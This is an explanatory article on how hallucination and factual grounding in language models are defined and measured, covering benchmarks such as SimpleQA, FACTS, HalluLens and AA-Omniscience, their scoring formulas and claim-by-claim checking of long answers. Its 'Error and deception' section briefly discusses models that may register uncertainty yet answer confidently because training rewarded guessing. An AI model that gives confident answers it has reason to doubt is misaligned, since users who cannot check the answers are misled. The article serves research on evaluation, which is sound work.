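# Measuring hallucination and factual grounding in language models

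## What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a claim that a language model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source the model was told to use. Language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce false statements in the same tone as true ones. When a user gives them a document to work from, they sometimes add claims that it does not contain. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* describes a 2023 case in which a lawyer used ChatGPT to research a legal brief and ended up citing court cases that did not exist.

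To count hallucinations, testers have to decide what to compare each claim with, what to do when the model declines to answer, and whether to accept a true statement that doesn't appear in the source. Testers make these decisions differently, so two published rates for the same model can differ even when both are accurate.

### Why fluency is no sign of truth

A model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes how likely each possible token is to come next, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often it passes over the most likely token. Developers train the model on an enormous body of text, then refine it using human trainers' judgments of its outputs. No step in generation checks the finished sentence against the world. The model still gets a great deal right, because a fact repeated on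 thousands of pages is also a likely continuation. For an obscure date, though, a wrong year fits the grammar and tone as well as the right one. Reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before answering, also generate those steps token by token. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, point out that current models are fluent by default, so sounding plausible no longer sets any group of answers apart.

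### Factuality and grounding

A claim is factual if it agrees with the world, as a reliable reference establishes it. A claim is grounded if a given source, such as a supplied document or a cited page, supports it. Suppose a user gives a model a leaflet about the Eiffel Tower and asks when the tower opened, according to the leaflet alone. The tower opened in 1889, so that answer is factual, but it is grounded only if the leaflet supports it.

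| What the leaflet prints | The model's answer | Factuality test | Grounding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 1889 | passes | passes |
| no date | 1889 | passes | fails |
| 1899, a misprint | 1899 | fails | passes |
| no date | 1899 | fails | fails |

If the source were a contract or a patient's record instead of a leaflet, the reader would need to know that everything in the answer came from it. This is why a correct date fails when the leaflet lacks it, though that may seem harsh. The misprint raises the opposite worry, because the model followed its instructions exactly and still passed on a falsehood.

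The two tests can also conflict. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks with a scoring rule, gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. A model that answers "Paris" when asked where the Games took place according to the document is right about the world but wrong about the document. *HalluLens* includes an earlier benchmark, FaithEval, which contains passages written to contradict common knowledge and accepts only the answer that follows the passage. Bang and colleagues report that models often revert to common knowledge in such cases, giving answers that a factuality test would mark correct.

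Citations can fail in two corresponding ways. A reference failure occurs when the cited source does not exist, as with the lawyer's invented cases, or when the citation misidentifies the source. A content failure occurs when the source exists but does not support the claim. Readers can detect an invented case by looking up its title, but they have to read the source to detect a content failure.

### Where an answer can come from

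A model can answer from parametric knowledge, which is what it can recall from training, from a document the user supplies, or from retrieval, in which software fetches documents or search results and places them in the model's input. The model can still recall its training after retrieval, so a correct answer may not depend on the retrieved text.

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, test these routes separately. One part poses 2,104 short questions and allows no tools. Another gives every model the same search engine, a third supplies a document and tells the model to use nothing else, and a fourth concerns images. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% on the questions from memory and 36.2% on the documents, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 30.7% from memory and 69.9% on the documents. Newer models have replaced both of these 2025 models, but the reversal is a good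 reason to distrust any unqualified claim that one model "hallucinates less" than another. The terminology can also mislead, because Cheng and colleagues call all of these abilities factuality, including the one that is purely grounding.

### What a grader can record

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, uses four grades for answers. Its example question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partially correct because it lacks the requested precision, and 28.0 is incorrect. A reply that the model is not certain of the value without checking a table counts as not attempted. Declining to answer or saying "I don't know" in this way is called abstention, or hedging in some benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues have no grade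 for partially correct answers, but they add an "unknown" grade for cases where the grader cannot tell whether the answer matches the reference.

Both benchmarks use a judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Cruder methods compare strings of characters. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, warn that a valid answer may be missing from the list of accepted wordings, so a failed match does not by itself establish a hallucination, let alone its cause.

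Most published figures are calculated from these grades. Coverage is the share of questions that a model attempts (the image test in FACTS instead uses the word for the presence of essential facts in an answer). The net score, which Jackson and colleagues introduced as the Omniscience Index, is correct minus incorrect answers, as a percentage of all questions. A hallucination rate is the share of output that is wrong or unsupported, and it is hard to interpret without knowing the denominator. Jackson and colleagues divide incorrect answers by all questions the model didn't answer correctly, including abstentions, while Bang and colleagues, in their short-answer test, divide by the questions it attempted. Over-refusal is declining a question that the model could have answered correctly. Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

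### The dispute over the word

In medicine, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus. Language models have no senses, so several researchers would drop the term. In a survey of researchers that Kim and colleagues cite, about 40% preferred "fabrication". Others favour "confabulation", the clinical term for false accounts that a patient gives to fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive.

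Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, argue that model output is better described as bullshit than as hallucination, using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without concern for whether it is true. They argue that lying and hallucinating both require some concern for truth, since a liar hides it and a person who hallucinates is trying to perceive it. In a later Scientific American article, they give the example of Macbeth's dagger. Macbeth's eyes normally work and have failed him once, whereas a chatbot produces falsehoods in the same way it produces truths. Hicks and colleagues distinguish soft bullshit, which involves only indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which also involves an attempt to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They hold that model output is at least soft bullshit, and they say that whether it is also hard depends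 on whether one can ascribe intentions to the model.

Calling all model output bullshit works as a warning to the public but not as a unit of measurement. Bullshit "need not be false", according to the passage from Frankfurt's essay quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*. If every output qualifies, including the true ones, counting bullshit can't separate wrong answers from right ones. Measuring errors requires a term for the wrong answers, and "hallucination" is now the usual one.

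Researchers have given "confabulation" different technical meanings. In a method that Terven and colleagues describe, it refers to arbitrary wrong answers, which software can detect because repeated samples disagree in meaning. Kim and colleagues use it only for errors that persist however the question is rephrased. A model that gives the same wrong date every time, even when the question is rephrased, is confabulating by Kim and colleagues' definition but not by the first.

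### Competing definitions

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the field's use of the term to machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage that the source document does not support, even a true one. Their work led to a distinction, standard since a 2023 survey by Ji and others, between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which cannot be verified from it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that this distinction requires a single explicit input, which a chatbot answering from memory does not have.

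Later authors filled the gap by treating the world as the source. One widely used scheme separates factuality errors, which conflict with the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the instructions or the supplied text. *HAD* (2025) builds on this scheme with eleven fine-grained categories. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the general sense more narrowly, as "plausible yet nonfactual content", which would exclude the correct but unsupported date in the Eiffel Tower example.

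HalluLens defines a hallucination as output inconsistent with what the model had access to. The hallucination is intrinsic if the output is inconsistent with the input, and extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the training data. Bang and colleagues argue that agreement with the world, which they call factuality, should be treated separately. For example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 might say that the latest Summer Olympics were the Tokyo Games, held in 2021. By late 2024 that answer was out of date, so it fails on factuality, but it matches the training data and is not a hallucination by their definition. The same holds for a popular myth that the model learned from its training text, so they reclassify TruthfulQA, a well-known set of questions that invite common misconceptions, as a test of factuality. A detailed description of a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse,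 which does not exist, is a hallucination by any definition.

Their main argument for separating invented answers from outdated ones is that the remedies differ. A model that abstains more often will invent fewer bookstores, but its information about Paris will still be outdated. Retrieval can supply the missing news. The distinction is useful to developers but less useful to someone who acts on the outdated answer. Jackson and colleagues explicitly take the opposing position and measure answers against authoritative publications rather than input or training data.

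Companies seldom publish their training data, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. For much the same reason, Cheng and colleagues require every answer in their test of memory to appear in Wikipedia. As a result, a test of "hallucination" and a test of "factuality" use similar short questions, with the same encyclopedia as the reference for the answers. The two definitions will mostly agree on stable facts, but they differ on facts that have changed and on popular falsehoods.

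The older labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have also changed in meaning. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) tests for intrinsic hallucination with passages that do not contain the answer to the question. An invented answer does not contradict the passage, so it would be extrinsic under the 2023 survey's definition. Bang and colleagues, however, count anything the input does not support as intrinsic. Anyone comparing intrinsic hallucination rates across papers has to check which definition each one uses.

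Liu and colleagues try to reconcile the camps by making their unstated choices explicit. Suppose a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination, while a researcher on open questions might not. In their framework, a tester must specify a reference world (the document, or the facts), a view (which part of that world the model can see) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when they disagree). The tester then splits the output into separate claims and labels each one true, false or unknown. The output is a hallucination if any claim is false, but unknown claims do not count. In another example, a model invents both a capital and a population for Freedonia, a country in a Marx Brothers film, although a retrieved page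 explains that the place is fictional and has no capital. The claim about the capital is false, but the population is unknown because no document confirms or contradicts it. The invented population therefore does not count as a hallucination, though it would under the summarisation researchers' rule.

Kim and colleagues also require the error to be confident, a condition unrelated to sources. They classify an answer such as "I am not sure, but maybe 1899" as expressed uncertainty rather than hallucination, because the reader can tell that it needs checking. They looked at 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four reported having done so in their own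 work.

They then sort the confident errors by asking each question again with different wording, instructions and sampling settings. If any variant produces the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion"; if none does, it is a confabulation. About ten paraphrases give reasonably stable labels, though more attempts can always turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion and never the reverse. If a model gives a confident false answer to the original question, never gets it right, and replies "I don't know" to just one variant, the question is classed as uncertainty and excluded from the hallucination count, even though a user who asked only once would have received the false answer.

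### Error and deception

Lying means saying something one believes to be false and intending the listener to believe it, and the grades in these tests don't measure belief or intent. A wrong year may come from a gap in the training data, a misprint in the document, a popular myth, or training that rewarded guessing. Liu and colleagues classify the last as an "incentive error", in which the model may register its own uncertainty and still answer confidently, and they would not call it a hallucination. But their formal definition depends only on the claims in the output, so it includes false answers of this kind. Kim and colleagues concede that nobody can verify from outside whether a model knows a fact, since a fact it never produces may be stored but inaccessible, or may never have been in the training data.

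If a model answers a question wrongly but a paraphrase of it correctly, that does not necessarily mean it was hiding the fact the first time. People can also know a fact and give the wrong answer without lying. In the puzzle that gave semantic illusions their name, people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, and they readily answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's.

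## Scoring short factual answers

The simplest way to measure hallucination is to ask a model many questions that each have one short correct answer. For example, the FACTS benchmark's test of memory includes a question about who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*, which was Tommy Morgan. A model can name him, name someone else, or reply that it doesn't know. Testers choose the questions, filter out the easy ones, give the model the rest, grade the replies and convert the grades into a score. The same grades can put different models first depending on the formula used to convert them.

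### SimpleQA and its correction

Many current tests of short factual answers follow SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024. It has 4,326 short questions, and its grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Cheng and colleagues adopted this grading scheme for FACTS with small changes. Jackson and colleagues based their net score on the SimpleQA paper's suggestion to give one point for a correct answer, zero for an abstention and a penalty for a wrong answer.

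SimpleQA is now mostly of historical interest. Some of its reference answers were wrong, some questions were near duplicates, and some topics were overrepresented. In 2025 Google researchers released SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions that addresses these faults. When a reference answer is wrong, a model that gives the true answer loses a point and a model that repeats the mistake gains one. These errors matter more as models improve. If 3% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong, they account for little of the error of a model that misses 60% of the questions, but for more than half the apparent error of a model that misses 5%.

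Researchers still use the original SimpleQA questions. *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (Siddiqui, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 of them to test a method for training models to abstain. A score on "SimpleQA" is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester names the version.

### Choosing and filtering the questions

A grader can mark a reply right or wrong only if the question has a single answer that will not change. Cheng and colleagues limit each question in FACTS Parametric, their test of memory, to one fact with a short answer, such as a name, a place or a number. They leave out yes-or-no questions, which a model could guess. If a fact changes over time, the question has to include a date, so "Who was the US president in 1995?" is acceptable and "Who is the US president?" is not. Some answers are accepted within a range. For the boiling point of the chemical triphosgene, the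 reference is 206 °C, but anything from 203 to 206 is acceptable.

Cheng and colleagues began with questions that reflect the interests of many users, then picked the least frequent topics among them, because popular topics are easier. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted an answer to each question using a search tool, and they kept the question only if a Wikipedia page in the search results supported the draft. They then tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on the questions without search, and dropped any question that at least one model answered correctly. Finally, three human annotators checked each remaining question and answer against the web, looked for a Wikipedia page that confirmed the fact, and corrected or rejected faulty items. Half of the final 2,104 questions are public and half are private, so developers cannot train their models on the whole test.

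FACTS Parametric includes only questions that five capable models had already missed. This filter keeps strong models from all scoring near 100%, but it also makes the questions harder than the ones users ordinarily ask. A model that gets 40% of them wrong would probably get a much smaller share of a user's everyday questions wrong, though nobody can calculate that share from the benchmark.

Jackson and colleagues automated most of this work for AA-Omniscience, using software built on OpenAI's GPT-5 that reads authoritative publications and writes questions from them. The original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The software also revises ambiguous questions. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many right answers, so the software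 narrowed it to the Privy Council case decided in 2020. The software discarded a question about the date on which the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, since someone can know Python thoroughly without knowing that date.

An automated pipeline can add topics and replace old questions with little work, which is an advantage over hand-written sets like SimpleQA. Jackson and colleagues concede that it may also favour models from the GPT-5 family, if GPT-5's way of phrasing questions is easier for them. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries, so the results are weak evidence of what a model knows about, for example, Brazilian tax law.

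### Asking and grading

AA-Omniscience, like FACTS Parametric, allows no documents or search tools. The wording of the prompt also affects the result. Jackson and colleagues tell the model to give only the answer, and to say so if it doesn't know or needs more context, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". They don't tell the model how many points it loses for a wrong answer, so the prompt doesn't set how confident the model should be before it answers. Without this advice, the same model would probably abstain less often and make more errors.

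Even when a question has one correct answer, the grader needs rules for near misses. In AA-Omniscience, version numbers must match exactly, so "1.5" is incorrect if the reference is 1.5.0. One example in the grading instructions is a question about which philosopher first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns. The sample reply is that the model doesn't know, but that it could be either of two philosophers, one of whom is correct. This counts as not attempted. The instructions are less consistent about numbers. "100.2 million" is accepted when the reference is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference is 28.

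A judge then applies the rules. Cheng and colleagues have Gemini 2.5 Pro grade each FACTS Parametric reply three times, then average the grades. Jackson and colleagues originally used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human graders better than the three other models they tried. Judges make errors, which add to the uncertainty in every score below.

### Five formulas and three models

Let c be the number of correct answers, i the number incorrect, p the number partially correct, a the number of abstentions, and N their total. Three hypothetical models are asked the same 1,000 questions and give no partially correct answers. Model A almost always answers, Model B abstains on 400 questions, and Model C abstains on 800.

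| | Formula | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | c | 500 | 400 | 150 |
| Incorrect | i | 450 | 200 | 50 |
| Abstained | a | 50 | 400 | 800 |
| Accuracy | c / N | **50%** | 40% | 15% |
| Accuracy when attempted | c / (c + i + p) | 52.6% | 66.7% | **75%** |
| F | harmonic mean of the two accuracies | **51.3%** | 50% | 25% |
| Net score | 100 × (c − i) / N | 5 | **20** | 10 |
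| AA's hallucination rate | i / (p + i + a) | 90% | 33.3% | **5.9%** |

Model A has the highest accuracy and the highest F. Model B has the best net score. Model C is right most often when it answers, and it has by far the lowest hallucination rate as Artificial Analysis defines it. Each model's developer could therefore truthfully advertise it as the most reliable by choosing which measure to report.

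Accuracy counts a wrong answer and an abstention the same, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Accuracy when attempted ignores abstentions, so a model can raise its score by answering very few questions. On a 1,000-question test, it could answer only the question it was most confident about and score 100%.

F is meant to balance the two. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of two numbers, so Model C's 15% and 75% give 25% rather than the ordinary average of 45%. The formula simplifies to 2c / (2N − a), which makes it easier to see that F still rewards a good deal of guessing. Suppose Model B attempts 100 of the questions it had skipped and gets 30 right. It now has 430 correct answers and 270 incorrect ones. Its F rises from 50% to 50.6%, although 70 of the 100 new answers are false, while its net score falls from 20 to 16.

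The net score falls whenever new guesses are wrong more often than right. Jackson and colleagues chose a penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer. They acknowledge that a model could score 0 by abstaining on every question, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested. The model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%.

AA's hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator. This is a reasonable way to isolate how a model behaves when it lacks the answer, but the rate can get worse when the model improves. Suppose Model B learns the answers to 200 of the questions on which it used to abstain, and nothing else changes. It still gives 200 wrong answers, but it now has 600 correct answers and 200 abstentions, so its hallucination rate rises from 33.3% to 50%.

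Model A gives false answers to 45% of all questions, and 47.4% of the answers it attempts are false. Its hallucination rate is 90% because that rate covers only the questions it did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. Someone who sees the 90% without this definition will probably think that nine answers in ten are false.

### Results from memory

The FACTS Parametric results contain the same kinds of disagreement. The table shows five of the 15 models that Cheng and colleagues tested in 2025. The last two columns, which are not in their results, come from applying Artificial Analysis' formulas to the published percentages, with every reply that was neither correct nor an abstention counted as incorrect.

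| Model | Accuracy | Abstained | Accuracy when attempted | F | Net score | AA's hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 77.6% | 77.0% | 54 | 94% |
| o3 | 57.0% | 1.9% | 58.2% | 57.6% | 16 | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 64.3% | 59.7% | 25 | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6% | 5.1% | 32.3% | 31.4% | −34 | 93% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 49.6% | 24.2% | 0 | 20% |

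Cheng and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5. The older o3 is 1.3 percentage points more accurate, but they give each accuracy a margin of 2.1 points either way, so the difference could easily come from the choice of questions. GPT-5 abstains about seven times as often and scores higher on F. It is also six points more accurate on the questions it attempts, a difference that is harder to attribute to the choice of questions. GPT-5 answered about 31% of all the questions wrongly, compared with about 41% for o3.

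GPT-5 mini resembles Model C. It answered only half as many questions correctly as Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it has a lower F. But Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 64% of the questions wrongly, compared with about 16% for GPT-5 mini. For someone who cannot check the answers, GPT-5 mini would be much safer, though often no help.

Gemini 3 Pro's results show the limits of AA's hallucination rate. It has the highest accuracy, accuracy when attempted and F of these 15 models, and would also have the highest net score. But it almost never abstains, so nearly all its failures are wrong answers and its hallucination rate is 94%. Gemini 2.5 Flash has almost the same rate but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers.

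### Results with a search engine

FACTS Search uses the same grades but lets the model look things up. Its 1,884 questions are meant to be hard to answer from memory, because they concern obscure subjects or require several facts in sequence. Because search tools differ in quality, every model uses the Brave Search API and receives the same description of it. A model can search several times before it answers.

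The questions come from four sources. Human raters wrote 328 of them, aiming for information that no single page of search results would supply. Another 932 replace the main subject of a simple Wikipedia question with a description, so "What is the birthplace of John Lennon?" becomes a question about the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse. A further 268 combine several Wikipedia articles, for example to find the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers. The remaining 356 chain together links in Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of entities and their relations, for example to find the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*.

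Three raters had to agree that each answer was correct, was the only possible answer, and was unlikely to change within five years. Cheng and colleagues then removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without search. They had also used Gemini models to filter out easier questions in two of the four groups. This may put Gemini models at a disadvantage, because the test excludes questions they answered correctly but keeps questions that only their competitors could answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest accuracy of the 15 models, at 60.0%, which may be partly because it was the model used in the last filter. Any disadvantage to Gemini models as a group did not prevent the newer Gemini 3 Pro from coming first, at 83.8%.

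Here too, the ranking depends on whether abstentions count against a model. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus correctly answered 88.9% of the questions it attempted, slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro's 87.6%. But it abstained on 26.9% of all questions, compared with 4.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, so its overall accuracy was only 65.0%. Models that searched more were not always more accurate. xAI's Grok 4 Fast averaged 4.7 searches per question, more than Gemini 3 Pro's 3.4, but its accuracy was only 67.3%.

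A model that answers poorly from memory can still use search well. GPT-5 mini had 16.0% accuracy in FACTS Parametric, where it abstained on 67.6% of questions, and 67.9% accuracy in FACTS Search, where it abstained on 22.5%. The two tests use different questions, so the 52-point gap doesn't measure how much search improved its answers. But it does suggest that a low score from memory is a poor reason to reject a model that will always have a search engine. Jackson and colleagues think cautious models with limited knowledge may suit systems that pass uncertain questions to other tools, though they add that a model still needs some knowledge to search well. In their example, a model that doesn't know the abbreviation MCP may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead of "Model Context Protocol", a standard for connecting models to software.

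### AA-Omniscience from launch to v1.1

When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, only three of the 36 models gave more correct answers than incorrect ones. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8 and an accuracy of 36%. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were both more accurate, at 39%, but GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it failed to get right (its hallucination rate). That is about 49% of all questions, for a net score of roughly −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, but an accuracy of just 16%. It answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, so it also gave more incorrect answers than correct ones.

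The best model also varied by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A hospital that chose the top model in the overall ranking would not have chosen the one that scored best in health.

Scores on the original questions rose quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a net score of 13 for Gemini 3 Pro, with an accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's. In a 2026 ranking by Jackson and colleagues, each measure had a different leader, much as in the three-model example. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest net score, at 33. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but its net score of 20 means that it answered another 37% of the questions wrongly. Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, giving wrong answers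 to 17% of the questions it did not get right.

In a still later ranking, Jackson and colleagues put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on net score, with 44. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. It is a very small model, with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Small models generally recall few facts, so it most likely abstained on nearly every question. The 1% rate is excellent as a measure of restraint, but it is not a reason to use the model as a source of facts.

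Changes in grading may explain part of the rise in scores from 4.8 to 44, but probably not much of it. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in August that more robust grading of several tests, including AA-Omniscience, had slightly raised scores on its general index.

In October 2026 the company replaced the test with AA-Omniscience v1.1. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company filtered out saturated questions, which no longer separate the models because most models answer them correctly. It also removed the 600 questions it had made public, added new ones, and fixed questions that were ambiguous or had errors. The grader is now GPT-5.6 Luna rather than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

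For these reasons, the difference between a v1 score and a v1.1 score is not a measure of progress. Suppose a model answers 3,600 of 6,000 questions correctly, an accuracy of 60%. If testers remove 1,000 questions that every model gets right, the same model has 2,600 correct answers out of 5,000, and its accuracy falls to 52%. Its hallucination rate by AA's formula would not change, because that formula ignores correct answers. New and repaired questions can also raise or lower every measure. Artificial Analysis notes that most models score lower on v1.1, but the net score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 43 to 46.

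In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so Fable 5.1 must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Its AA hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all questions it didn't answer correctly, is therefore about 69% (22/32). Because the published figures are rounded, the rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 73%.

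Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54. The same arithmetic in reverse gives an accuracy of about 59%, with wrong answers to about 5% of all questions. Fable 5.1 therefore answers roughly nine more questions in every hundred correctly than Carbon does, and about 17 more wrongly. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

Press coverage has confused these measures. In the headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), Tom's Hardware calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate. Artificial Analysis reports the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, for a different Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, and ranks Carbon second. Carbon ranks first in net score, which also depends on how much a model knows. Argon is not in the top three for net score, and because it makes so few errors, its accuracy must be below about 49%.

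The company's general index of model ability uses two measures from AA-Omniscience instead of the net score. Accuracy counts for 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. These weights would rank the three invented models in the same order as the net score does, with Model B first, Model C second and Model A last.

Small differences in these rankings deserve little weight. Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times each on the original test and found a standard deviation below 0.005, apparently on a scale from −1 to 1, which would be half a point of net score. This shows only that a model's score barely changes when it answers the same questions again. A different set of 3,000 questions on the same topics would give a somewhat different score. For a model with Fable 5.1's mix of right and wrong answers, the 95% margin of error from the choice of questions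 is about three points either way. The margin on a difference between two models can be smaller because both answer the same questions, but Opus 5.5's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 is still weak evidence that it is more reliable.

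## Checking long answers claim by claim

A short answer can get a single grade, but a biography or research summary contains dozens of statements, some right and some wrong. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information each, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Testers therefore split long answers into separate claims and check each one.

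Suppose a model writes: "Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower for the 1889 World's Fair. It is the loveliest structure in Paris, and it was the tallest in the world until 1950." A typical check has six steps:

1. Split the answer into atomic claims, each with one piece of information. This answer has four: Eiffel's company built the tower, the tower was for the 1889 fair, it is the loveliest structure in Paris, and it was the tallest in the world until 1950.
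2. Rewrite each claim so that a reader can understand it alone, which researchers call decontextualisation. Here, "it" becomes "the Eiffel Tower".
3. Drop whatever nobody can check, such as the claim about loveliness.
4. Look for evidence on each remaining claim, either in a fixed source such as Wikipedia or through a web search.
5. Label each claim as supported or unsupported. The tower lost its height record in 1930, so the last claim is unsupported.
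6. Combine the labels into a score. Two of the three claims that remain are supported, so the answer's factual precision is 67%.

The order of these steps varies. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), the model first selects the checkable part of a sentence, then adds the missing context, and then splits the result into claims. It can also mark a sentence as making no sense out of context, and that sentence then goes unchecked. A judge model now usually carries out most of these steps, and a mistake at any of them can change the score.

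### FActScore

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. Human annotators corrected a machine-made list of the atomic facts in each biography, and other annotators compared those facts with English Wikipedia. Precision was 42.5% for InstructGPT (an early OpenAI model), 58.3% for ChatGPT, and 71.5% for Perplexity, which used a search engine. These scores are for systems from 2023 and are weak evidence about current ones.

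ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the people most often mentioned online to 16% for the most obscure. All three systems also made more errors later in a biography, a pattern that a test with one-line answers cannot detect. Min and colleagues suggest that this happens because the best-known facts tend to come first and an early error leads to others.

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version, which retrieves passages from Wikipedia and uses a language model to judge whether each claim is true. For each of the three systems, the best version's average score was within two percentage points of the human score, though the same version was not best for all three. ChatGPT was better than a weaker judge at labelling individual claims, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported ones, so its overall score could be too high. The weaker judge's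 overall score was closer to the human one because its mistakes cancelled out. An automatic score can therefore rank systems well even if the method doesn't reliably identify which sentences to distrust.

### From SAFE to the methods of 2026

FActScore was designed for biographies. In 2024 Wei and colleagues extended the approach with LongFact, a set of GPT-4-written prompts on 38 topics, and SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. SAFE checks claims with Google instead of Wikipedia. Its judge writes a search query for each claim, reads the results and refines the query, up to five times. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a Wikipedia search to save money. The resulting counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones.

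SAFE kept FActScore's instructions for splitting text, which work badly on other kinds of writing. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that SAFE extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". From one sentence about Longwood House, it extracted four overlapping claims, that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. An answer can therefore gain or lose four points on a single sentence.

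VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state together with the details needed to identify it. The extraction model also receives the neighbouring sentences, so it can replace pronouns with what they refer to. Human raters preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. In short stories, where there is almost nothing to check, VeriScore extracted 0.03 claims per sentence, compared with about two in biographies.

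Because VeriScore is selective, it misses some verifiable information. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) compared several methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. SAFE's instructions produced about three times as many claims as VeriScore's. VeriScore's claims captured only 56% of the verifiable information, compared with 87% for SAFE, but SAFE also included about three quarters of the unverifiable material. Metropolitansky and Larson's own method, Claimify, captured 88% and included only 11% of the unverifiable material. It also sets aside a sentence if readers could not agree on what it means. Metropolitansky and Larson are not neutral judges of their own method, but the large differences show that two testers can report different precision for the same answer because they split it into claims differently.

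Splitting claims also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of the claim that California and New York banned plastic bags. It splits into one claim per state, but one could also extract "California exists", which is true and would raise the score.

Splitting an answer into claims can also remove context that a claim needs. In one of their examples, a podcast host's free-market views clash with John Smith's support for government regulation in an episode about electric vehicles. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a search might find that he opposes regulating healthcare, and the judge would then mark a correct sentence as unsupported. They checked claims with and without the missing context, and the verdict changed for about one claim in eight for each of the four extraction methods.

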